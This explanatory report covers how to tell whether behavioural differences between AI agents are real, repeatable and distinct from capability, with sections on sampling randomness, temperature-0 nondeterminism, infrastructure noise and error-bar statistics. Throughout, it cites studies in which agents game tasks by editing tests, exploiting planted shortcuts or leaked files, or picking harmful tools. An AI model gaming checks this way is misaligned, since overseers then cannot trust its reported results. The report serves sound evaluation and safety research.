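# Whether behavioural differences between AI agents survive repeated runs and are more than differences in capability

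## What does it mean to say that two agents behave differently?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps. At each step it acts, for example by reading a file, running a program or sending a message, and then uses the result to choose the next step. Researchers compare agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Most benchmarks measure how often an agent succeeds. Others measure how it behaves along the way, such as how often it cheats, refuses or takes a risk, and researchers usually report these results as one percentage per model. A gap between two models' percentages can have causes other than a difference in character. It may be an accident of the particular attempts, in which case it would disappear if the researchers ran the benchmark again, or it may exist only because one model is more capable than the other.

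An invented example helps distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a benchmark contains 20 programming jobs. In each one, the agent must repair a faulty program until it passes a set of tests, and the instructions forbid the shortcut of editing the tests. Two models attempt every job five times, which makes 100 attempts per model. Model A takes the shortcut in 6% of its attempts and model B in 15%.

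### Agents, scenarios and runs

A language model only produces text. The software around it, the harness, supplies the instructions, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and ends the attempt when time runs out. The agent is the model and the harness together. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word this way, as does *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which calls the harness a "scaffold". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define the model narrowly, as the mathematical function with its learned parameters, and treat everything around it as part of the background conditions of the test. On either view, if A worked in one company's coding tool and B in another's, the harnesses may account for part of the gap.

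*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on hidden data. Each agent ran in its usual harness, so the researchers reran two of the models in a shared one to check whether the harness explained the differences between them. The cheating rate of GPT-5.4 went from 50.9% to 58.0%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither shift was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the harness does not explain the differences between models. That conclusion seems a little strong, because the two rates moved towards each other and the raw gap between them fell from about 20 points to 9.

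Each of the 20 jobs in the example is a scenario, and each complete attempt at one is a run. The record of everything the agent wrote, did and observed during a run is its trajectory. Anthropic's guide calls these a task, a trial and a transcript, and other authors mix the terms. Runs of one agent on one scenario differ partly because the model samples its words at random. A seed is the number that starts such a random process. Some seeds also change the scenario. In *EMemBench* (2026), a memory benchmark that uses games, the seed affects random events in the text games and the map layout in the visual one.

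### Capability, propensity and general capability

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. By Harding and Sharadin's more careful definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it were to "try". A single run is therefore not enough to show whether a model has a capability. A model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, and a model can also succeed without having the capability. In their example, a model told to answer 57 to every question gives the right answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, without adding anything. Similarly, an agent that overwrites a test file while tidying a folder has not shown that it can cheat, although an automatic detector would probably count the run as cheating.

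Propensity is how often an agent does something when it could also do otherwise. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally contrast what a subject can do with what it "tends" to do. Because the definition requires that the agent could do otherwise, the 6% measures A's propensity only if A was able to edit the tests in those 100 runs. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object that common tests of propensity mix it up with capability whenever the situations vary in difficulty.

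General capability is the common level of performance that a model shows across many unrelated ability benchmarks. It does not always match the model's capability for one behaviour. For example, a model that leads every leaderboard still cannot edit the tests if its harness does not let it write files.

### Four explanations of the same gap

A difference between two agents may be due to chance. Even if both show a behaviour at a true rate of 10%, two batches of 100 runs will seldom contain exactly ten cases each. Prasad and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes cheated and sometimes did not on tasks of identical structure, and they describe cheating as a stochastic tendency. Results can vary more on long tasks, because a small early difference changes the later steps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports scores for five models under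 ten seeds each. The scores were largely stable when the model had to respond once, but moved by up to about 3% over several turns. Testing whether a difference is due to chance requires a fresh set of runs with new seeds, and enough of them for the expected error to be smaller than the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not help, because it gives a precise estimate for one arbitrary configuration when the benchmark was meant to represent a range of them.

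The choice of scenarios could also explain the difference. All 15 of B's cases might come from three jobs in which it edits the tests every time. Without those three jobs B would never cheat, and with three more like them its rate would nearly double. Fresh runs of the same 20 jobs would not reveal this problem, because they would reproduce the 15%.

There is a lot of evidence that scenarios matter this much. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of cheating opportunity in text games. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited a bug in the game's code in 8% of trajectories, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 40%. When the opportunity was a leaked file with the opponent's instructions, Gemini read it in 34.3% of trajectories and GPT-5.4 mini in none. Which model is more inclined to cheat therefore depends on the kind of cheating, though the individual figures are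 rough because each game had only five trajectories. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent cheated in any run on a task involving a set of competition mathematics problems, while most runs on a tool-calling task were flagged. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating was far more common on the 9 ambiguous programming problems than on the 145 clearly specified ones.

The wording of a single item can change a result by more than the gap in the example. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave a harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings about it unchanged. The rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose harmful tools rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. To rule out an unrepresentative choice of scenarios, researchers need to state the range of scenarios they intend to cover and test new ones from that range.

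If the difference is one of capability, A held back less often than it appears, because in some runs it never got far enough to edit anything. Something like this may have happened in the study by Prasad and colleagues. Kimi K2.5 looked like the most honest of the seven agents, with a cheating rate of 20.8% against 50.0% for GPT-5.4. But 99 of Kimi's 178 judged runs contained no logged experiment. Among the runs with a logged experiment, its rate was 46.8%, and the gap to GPT-5.4 almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 76% under the same filter. An agent can therefore have a low cheating rate because it hardly took part. An empty log doesn't prove inability, though, since the agent may have misread the instructions or given up early.

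Most readers take "behave differently" to mean a difference in propensity, where both agents could have edited the tests or left them alone, but B edited them more often. A test that makes capability irrelevant from the start is a better way to identify such a difference than ruling out other explanations. Sehwag and colleagues offer the agent a safe tool and a harmful one that would both complete the task, so picking the safe one requires no extra skill. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write questions easy enough that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect a bias than a lack of ability.

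The four explanations can all be true at once. Part of the nine-point gap between A and B may be due to luck, part to three unusual jobs, part to A's lack of skill, and the rest to B's greater readiness to cheat.

### Three senses of "it is only capability"

Sceptics often say that a behavioural difference is just a difference in capability. This can mean that the weaker agent cannot perform the behaviour, that the ranking of models on the behaviour follows their general capability, or that higher capability causes the tendency. These claims need different evidence and have different consequences.

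**Inability** concerns one agent in one scenario. An evaluator can check for it directly by telling A to edit the tests, on the same jobs and in the same harness, and seeing whether it reliably can. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that in some of their more complicated settings, weaker models had trouble making enough progress for cheating to be possible. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports lower cheating rates on a harder set of programming problems than on an easier one, and attributes the difference to the cheat being harder to carry out.

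Low capability can also raise the rate of cheating. Roth and colleagues made their games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, while leaving the agent access to a file with the solution. Cheating rose with difficulty for most models and games. A low-capability agent may therefore cheat rarely because it cannot manage the cheat, or often because it cannot do the task honestly.

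**Ranking** is a claim about a population of models, so A and B alone cannot support it. With only two models, the one that cheats more must be either the stronger or the weaker, which is not enough to show a pattern. Researchers need many models, with a behaviour rate for each and a measure of general capability that does not come from the same scenarios.

Findings so far disagree on whether differences in behaviour follow capability. *SpecBench* (2026) measures cheating by coding agents as the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. The measure itself may explain part of this relationship, because a weak model that honestly writes poor code will also do worse on the hidden tests. Sehwag and colleagues used a design in which the model's choice does not depend on skill, and found that propensity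 was largely unrelated to general capability. The contrast suggests that a ranking can follow capability because of how researchers score the behaviour, and not only because of what the models are inclined to do.

**Causation** is the hardest of the three to establish, because researchers have to change capability and leave everything else alone. A correlation across models is not enough, since more capable models also tend to be newer and to have been trained differently. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues come closest to changing capability alone. They compared four open models with versions that had gone through further reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. In all four pairs, the version with further training exploited flawed task specifications more often, with increases of 32% to 170%.

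This probably does not isolate capability. The average relative increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, so the models could also have picked up a habit from coding exercises in training. Some of the increase must also reflect the untrained versions' inability, since they were the ones that got stuck. A second experiment avoids both problems by varying how long the same finished model reasons. All the models cheated more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases, and every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning at all. This evidence makes it plausible that capability affects cheating, but the effect is probably not uniform.

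Only inability removes the difference in propensity. If A cannot edit the tests, we can't predict from its clean record how it will behave after an upgrade. If the ranking follows general capability, B is still more willing to cheat, but someone could have guessed that from the two models' exam scores. If capability causes the cheating, B still cheats more, and whoever deploys it has to deal with that.

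### Why recurrence is a separate question

Suppose that A can never find the test files, so it edits them in none of its first 100 runs and none of the next 100, while B edits them in about 15% of runs each time. This difference persists across repeated runs, but it is entirely due to ability. Now suppose instead that A and B are equally capable and each has a true rate of 10%. In the first 100 runs of each agent, A edits the files 6 times and B 15 times, but in the next 100 the counts are 11 and 9. The original gap was due to chance. We would need fresh runs to detect the problem in the second case, and a test of whether A can edit the files to detect the problem in the first.

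Published work on agents' traits has done more to test whether differences recur than whether they are more than differences in capability. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) extracted 318 features of action and language from the trajectories of 80 models. They kept the 79 that were steady across runs within a task, carried over from one task to another, and distinguished models from each other. None of these filters removes the part of a feature that follows general capability. One of the resulting traits, planfulness, is higher in newer models and correlates with success at the task. It may be a lasting difference in working style, a by-product of being better at the work, or some of each, and rerunning the agents would not show which.

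## Why do repeated runs of the same agent give different results?

If agent B repeats the 20 programming jobs, the model and instructions stay the same, but B samples different words, its tools may respond at a different speed, and the provider may process its requests on different hardware. What we can learn from a rerun about the gap between A and B depends on which of these conditions vary.

### What a seed does and does not fix

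A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens, where T is a setting called the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with four possible moves, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, passes the case to a human with 20.2%, asks a question with 14.2% and refuses with 1.9%. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 leads to the lookup, and one between 0.637 and 0.839 sends the case to a human.

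The seed determines the random numbers that the software draws, but it reproduces a text only if the probabilities are also the same at every step. Two copies of a model with the same weights, prompt and seed will produce the same text as long as their calculations agree exactly, because each matching token gives them the same context for the next. Some companies let users send a seed with each request, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these companies may promise only to try to reproduce the output, because their servers can change. A provider can also update the model without changing its name, and later runs would then test a different agent.

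Some seeds also change the scenario. In *EMemBench*, a new seed gives the agent a new map as well as a new attempt, so the variation across seeds comes from both. The standard deviation of GPT-5.1's accuracy across seeds was 3.6 points in the text games and 4.5 points in the visual game. For the two Qwen models it was 2.0 and 1.2 points. The paper describes this variation as limited, but GPT-5.1's 4.5 points is larger than the 1.7-point difference between its visual-game scores with and without an added memory system.

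Some benchmarks use a second language model to play the user. This model also samples its words, so its messages can vary between runs even when the agent's seed is fixed. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* used Claude 4 as the user and added a sentence to its instructions because it occasionally replied as if it were the assistant. An agent could otherwise fail a run because of the simulated user's mistake.

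Fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a slow tool from timing out. Researchers can record the tools' replies and play them back, but this works only while the agent keeps making the same requests. The wording of a reply may also matter. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded what an agent observed in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, without changing the state of the task. The agent's next planned move matched the original in only 49% of steps, although some of the mismatch may come from querying the model a second time.

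### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. In the customer-service example, the probability of the lookup rises from 63.7% to 86.9% when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so most software simply takes the top-scoring token every time. Although this involves no random numbers, hosted models often still give different outputs for identical prompts.

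The cause is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1000 gives 1000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1000.8, which rounds to 1001. A common explanation for why the order varies between runs is that graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions at once and combine them in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls this explanation incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data on a GPU gives exactly the same result every time.

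The batch size varies between requests, because a server processes requests from many customers together and the number it combines depends on how busy it is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can receive slightly different scores. The developer Simon Willison quotes the laboratory's point that this also affects services that run on processors other than GPUs.

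These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. But as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally likely, and the rest of the text may then differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites observations of such changes at temperature 0 in live services and offline tests. An agent may write many thousands of tokens in a run, so it has many chances to reach a near-tie.

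Researchers who run a model themselves can partly fix this problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the SGLang serving software that splits up its sums in the same way for every batch size. But the hardware still has to stay the same. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the number and type of GPUs, and the precision of the arithmetic, also change the output and accuracy of reasoning models at temperature 0. Researchers who test a hosted model usually can't control the serving software, the hardware or the precision.

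### How much scores vary in practice

The most detailed measurements come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, published in February 2026. The study tested three models on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, on which automated tests decide whether the agent has succeeded. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in coding) and the larger coding model Devstral-2. Each model worked in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, at its usual temperature and at temperature 0, which makes 12 configurations. Ten runs per task in each configuration produced 60,000 trajectories.

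We can divide the ten runs per task into ten rounds, each with one attempt at all 500 tasks. Most papers report the score from a single round. The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across rounds.

| Model and harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
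| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst rounds were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 solved 19.8% of the tasks in one round and 25.2% in another. If someone had published these as the scores of an old and a new agent, readers would have seen a 5.4-point improvement, even though both scores came from the same agent.

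Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. A standard deviation estimated from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter, so we would not conclude that temperature 0 makes agents less stable, but it clearly did not make them repeatable. This was true of both Devstral-2, which the researchers used through its developer's hosted service, and the other two models, which they ran on their own machines.

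At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview also scored 11 points lower in one harness and 15 points lower in the other, while Devstral-2 scored about the same. A researcher who chooses temperature 0 to make runs repeatable may gain little repeatability, and may test an agent that performs quite differently from the one people use.

The standard deviations are only one or two points because each score is an average over 500 tasks. With the same instability per task, the score from a single round of our 20 programming jobs would have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, close to the gap between A and B.

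### Success in any run and success in every run

An average also hides how often the agent's results differ on the same task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* uses two measures to bring this out. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

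pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs. Any five of those runs must include a success, because there are only three failures, so pass@5 is 100%. Only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no failure, so pass^5 is 8.3%.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. So five runs should include both successes and failures on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% on a single attempt, 76.2% in at least one of five and 49.1% in all five. Retries could help a great deal even at temperature 0, where the largest gain from one attempt to the best of five was 24.9 points, for Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym.

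The same calculation works for behaviour if we count runs in which the agent edits the tests instead of runs in which it succeeds. If B's 15% all comes from three jobs, as in the earlier example, the any-of-five and all-of-five figures are both 15%. If B instead has a 15% chance of editing the tests on every job, the any-of-five figure is about 56% and the all-of-five figure is almost zero. The average rate is the same in both cases, but the difference matters to someone deploying B, who could look for what the three jobs have in common in the first case but would have no safe group of jobs in the second.

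### How a small difference grows

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also reports the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. Temperature 0 delayed the split, but not by much for runs of this length, as the median split came within the first 1% of the trajectory.

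In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a web framework, so that code could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

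We can't tell from two runs whether this one word decided the outcome. The runs could have diverged at many later points, and most changes of wording probably don't affect the result. To measure the word's effect, we would need to restart the agent many times from each version and compare the success rates.

Each token becomes part of the context for the next one, and each action changes what the agent observes before it acts again. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that queries a database for active customers in one run and for active and pending customers in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens, but they return different records, which the agent uses to decide what to do next.

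If differences build up in this way, longer interactions should vary more. In the ten-seed test of tool calling in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, results did vary more on multi-turn tasks than on single-turn ones. This is suggestive, but the two kinds of task differ in more than length.

Huang and colleagues developed a method that hides an identifying mark in an agent's choices by having the agent list its possible next moves with a probability for each. They compared these lists across repeated runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On the tool-use benchmark ToolBench, the divergence was 0.07 at the first step and 0.18 over the whole run. On ALFWorld, it was 0.08 at the first step and 0.46 overall. The agents began with similar plans and moved apart as their histories diverged. The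 agents stated these probabilities themselves, so the figures may not match how often they would make each move. The researchers attribute the larger overall divergence on ALFWorld to its wider choice of actions, but they also used a different model there, so we can't be sure.

### Computing resources

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that an agent's score can depend on the machine it runs on. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six different resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The limits ranged from stopping a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory to having no limit at all. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, and the share of tasks lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

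Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1% but did not detectably change the score, because most of the runs that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. Above that limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could complete approaches that had previously needed too much memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of software packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. A difference in working habits can therefore look like a difference in ability, depending on the machine.

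The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten runs each. Something similar might happen with undesirable behaviour, because if the system stops a run early, the agent may never get as far as editing the tests.

Repeating the runs under the same limit will not average this out, because the limit pushes every run in the same direction. Details of the harness can have a similar effect. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, two ways of presenting the same conversation history to the model produced scores about 6 to 8 points apart, more than the variation between seeds. Traffic on the provider's servers, by contrast, changes over time. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day but has not measured the effect. It suggests spreading runs over different times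 of day and several days.

### New runs and new training

Everything so far concerns repeated runs of one trained model, but training also involves chance. The random seed can determine the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which attempts the model makes and learns from. Training again with a new seed therefore produces a different model.

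This limits what we can learn from reruns. A thousand runs of B could establish that B edits the tests about 15% of the time, but not whether B's training method tends to produce models that cheat. For that we would need several models trained by the same method with different seeds. The sample size would be the number of models, however many times we ran each one.

Training seeds can affect results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times with the same settings on a simulated running task. When they split the ten results into two groups of five, the averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge and colleagues ran 2,100 trials adapting the early language model BERT to four language tasks, changing only the seeds. Accuracy varied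 substantially, and the starting values and the order of the data contributed about equally to the variation. Both studies measured performance, so they do not show how much a tendency such as cheating would vary.

More recent work on agents shows how easily repeated testing can be confused with repeated training. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* compares versions of Qwen3-4B trained on single-turn and on multi-turn examples. On multi-turn tasks, the original model scored 22.7 ± 0.9, the single-turn version 20.2 ± 0.6 and the multi-turn version 15.9 ± 0.4. The paper states that the training results come from a single run, so the margins presumably reflect repeated testing of the same trained models. The scores are good evidence that this particular multi-turn model is worse than the original, but much weaker evidence that multi-turn training generally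 does harm, because a second training run might have produced a model with a different score.

Agreement between separately trained models can partly make up for not repeating each training run with different seeds. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, and cheating rose with further reinforcement learning in all four, which one unusual seed is unlikely to explain. However, the size of the increase differed a lot between pairs. Because each pair has only one further-trained version, we can't tell how much of that variation comes from the training methods and how much from chance.

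Outside researchers cannot retrain commercial models with a new seed. Their reruns can support a claim about the particular model a company released, but are not enough to support one about how the company trains its models. Comparing successive releases is only a rough substitute for retraining, since the company may also have changed the training data and methods.

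## How many scenarios and runs are needed to compare two models?

More runs reduce the error from run variation, but only more scenarios reduce the error from the choice of scenarios. How to divide a budget between runs and scenarios depends on the size of each error. Miller (2024) applied standard experimental statistics to this problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and much of current practice builds on his formulas. He treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imagined pool. A model's benchmark score then estimates its score on the whole pool, and the standard error of this estimate is the typical distance between the two scores.

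### The standard error of a difference

Suppose two models, A and B, each attempt the same N scenarios K times. In scenario i, A shows the behaviour with true probability a_i and B with true probability b_i, so the true difference is b_i − a_i. We call the variance of this difference across scenarios D.

We don't observe the true difference, because each model makes only K runs. A single run of A counts as 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't, which gives it a variance of a_i(1 − a_i). Averaging K independent runs divides that variance by K, and the same holds for B. Let R be the run variance of the two models added together and averaged over scenarios. The observed difference in a scenario then has a variance of D + R/K. Averaging over N independent scenarios divides this by N, so

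standard error = √((D + R/K) / N)

In another invented case, N = 60, D = 0.04 and R = 0.20, and A shows the behaviour in 19% of runs and B in 29%. With one run per scenario, the standard error is √(0.24/60), or 6.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed 10-point difference, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points. With five runs per scenario, the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the interval runs from 3 to 17 points, which excludes zero.

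Unlimited runs per scenario would reduce the error only to √(0.04/60), or 2.6 points. The remaining error comes from which 60 scenarios were chosen, and only adding scenarios can lower it. Four times as many would halve it. For a fixed number of runs, new scenarios also reduce the error more than repeats do. With 240 runs per model, the error is 3.9 points if the runs are spread over 60 scenarios and 3.2 points if each run uses a different scenario.

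Lowering the temperature doesn't get around this limit. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, giving a variance of 1/12. At temperature 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. This removes the variance between runs, but more runs can't reduce the variance between questions.

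To calculate the standard error of a finished comparison, researchers can average each model's runs within each scenario, subtract one model's average from the other's, and divide the standard deviation of the N differences by √N. They need to know D and R separately only when planning a new comparison, to choose N and K.

### What pairing does

D is small in the example because both models attempted the same scenarios. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Suppose each model's true rate has a variance of 0.08 across scenarios, and the two models' rates have a correlation of 0.75. The covariance is 0.06, so D is 0.16 − 0.12 = 0.04. If B had attempted a separate set of 60 scenarios, there would be no covariance to subtract. The standard error at five runs would be 5.8 points rather than 3.7, and the 10-point difference would no longer be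 clear.

Pairing works only if the scenarios are the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a planned experiment in which one arm changed the software repository before showing it to the agent and the other did not. The tasks had the same names in both arms, but the agents would have received different tasks, so the pairing was invalid.

Giving both models the same seed does not pair their random choices. In the customer-service example, a draw of 0.7 sent the case to a human, but the same draw would lead to the lookup in a model that gave the lookup a 75% probability. Models with different vocabularies may turn the same draw into unrelated words, and once their texts differ, each later draw applies to a different context. The chance errors of A and B are therefore practically independent, so R is a simple sum and there is no reason to match A's first run with B's.

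Shared randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models when they are very similar. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, fed the same random numbers to pairs of models with a common vocabulary, using a sampling method under which similar probabilities tend to produce the same token. For closely related models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, this gave the same precision with up to 75% fewer samples. For very different models, the correlation was essentially zero. The benchmark tests also used short tasks, and agents have far more opportunity to diverge. However, using the same seed to generate the scenario, such as a game map, does pair the models.

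### How large the two variances are

The ten-round test of SWE-Bench-Verified described earlier gives an empirical estimate of run variance. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between rounds. The variance of a round's score is the average run variance per task divided by the number of tasks, so the average run variance per task is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11.

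If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, the run variance would be 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23, and rounds would differ by about 2.1 points. The observed run variance is half of 0.23 because the tasks are not equally hard. The agent nearly always solves some and nearly always fails others, and these tasks add little run variance. The other 0.11 or so is variance between tasks, which cannot be measured by repeating the same 500 tasks.

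This calculation is rough because it uses a standard deviation from ten rounds, but the results for repeated success support the same conclusion. If every task had the same chance of success, the agent would have solved about 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5% all five times. It actually solved 52.9% and 15.5%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends calculating run variance within each question and averaging the results, instead of comparing total scores across runs. In its simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

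Wang also measured the errors in more than 100,000 comparisons between models. Once he paired the models by question, variation between runs usually added more error than differences in the models' true performance gap from question to question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from run variation. Repeating runs is therefore often worthwhile when researchers compare ability.

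Extra runs of each scenario may help less when researchers compare behaviour. All of Wang's data measure correctness, and he leaves open whether the pattern he found holds elsewhere. He attributes it to models of similar ability tending to get the same questions wrong. We have less reason to expect models to cheat in the same scenarios. In the text games of Roth and colleagues, which of two models cheated more depended on the kind of cheating. Such reversals make D, the variation across scenarios in the difference between the models, large, so researchers need more scenarios.

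### Runs and scenarios that are not independent

The original example of 20 programming jobs, with 6 cases for A and 15 for B, shows how counting runs instead of scenarios can make a gap look more certain than it is. If we treat the 200 runs as independent observations, the nine-point gap has a standard error of 4.3 points and is significant at the 5% level. But suppose all 15 of B's cases come from three jobs and A's six are spread over six other jobs. The difference between B and A is then 100 points on three jobs, −20 points on six and zero on eleven. These 20 differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, so the standard error is 40/√20, or 9 points, which is as large as the gap.

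The design effect measures how much precision we lose when observations come in clusters, such as several runs of one scenario. Suppose a cluster has m runs, each with variance v, and any two of them have a correlation of r. Adding up the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances and dividing by m² gives a variance for their average of

(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the runs were independent, the variance would be v/m, so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. For DeepSWE-preview, r is about 0.5, because half of the total variance of 0.23 lies between tasks. With ten runs per task, the design effect is therefore 5.5, and the 5,000 runs estimate the agent's general success rate about as precisely as 900 runs on separate tasks would.

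The formula for a paired difference treats the scenario as the unit, so it allows for repeated runs of a scenario but not for scenarios that resemble one another. Miller tested the effect of such resemblance on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error was 1.9 times larger when he grouped the versions of each problem than when he treated all 2,500 questions as independent. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping the questions by passage made it three times larger.

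Agent benchmarks have the same problem when their designers produce many scenarios from a few templates. Suppose the 60 scenarios in our example are five versions each of 12 templates, and the observed differences within a template correlate at 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the standard error at five runs rises from 3.7 to 6.3 points, and the 10-point difference again can't be distinguished from zero. Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error from whole clusters, which here are the templates.

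### Planning a comparison

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. To achieve this, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the test, plus 0.84 so that bad luck spoils the result only one time in five. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for N gives Miller's formula for the number of scenarios, in our symbols:

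N = 7.85 × (D + R/K) / δ²

The table applies this to the invented case.

| Runs per scenario | Standard error with 60 scenarios | Scenarios needed to detect 10 points | Scenarios needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 189 | 754 |
| 2 | 4.8 points | 110 | 440 |
| 5 | 3.7 points | 63 | 252 |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 48 | 189 |
| Unlimited | 2.6 points | 32 | 126 |

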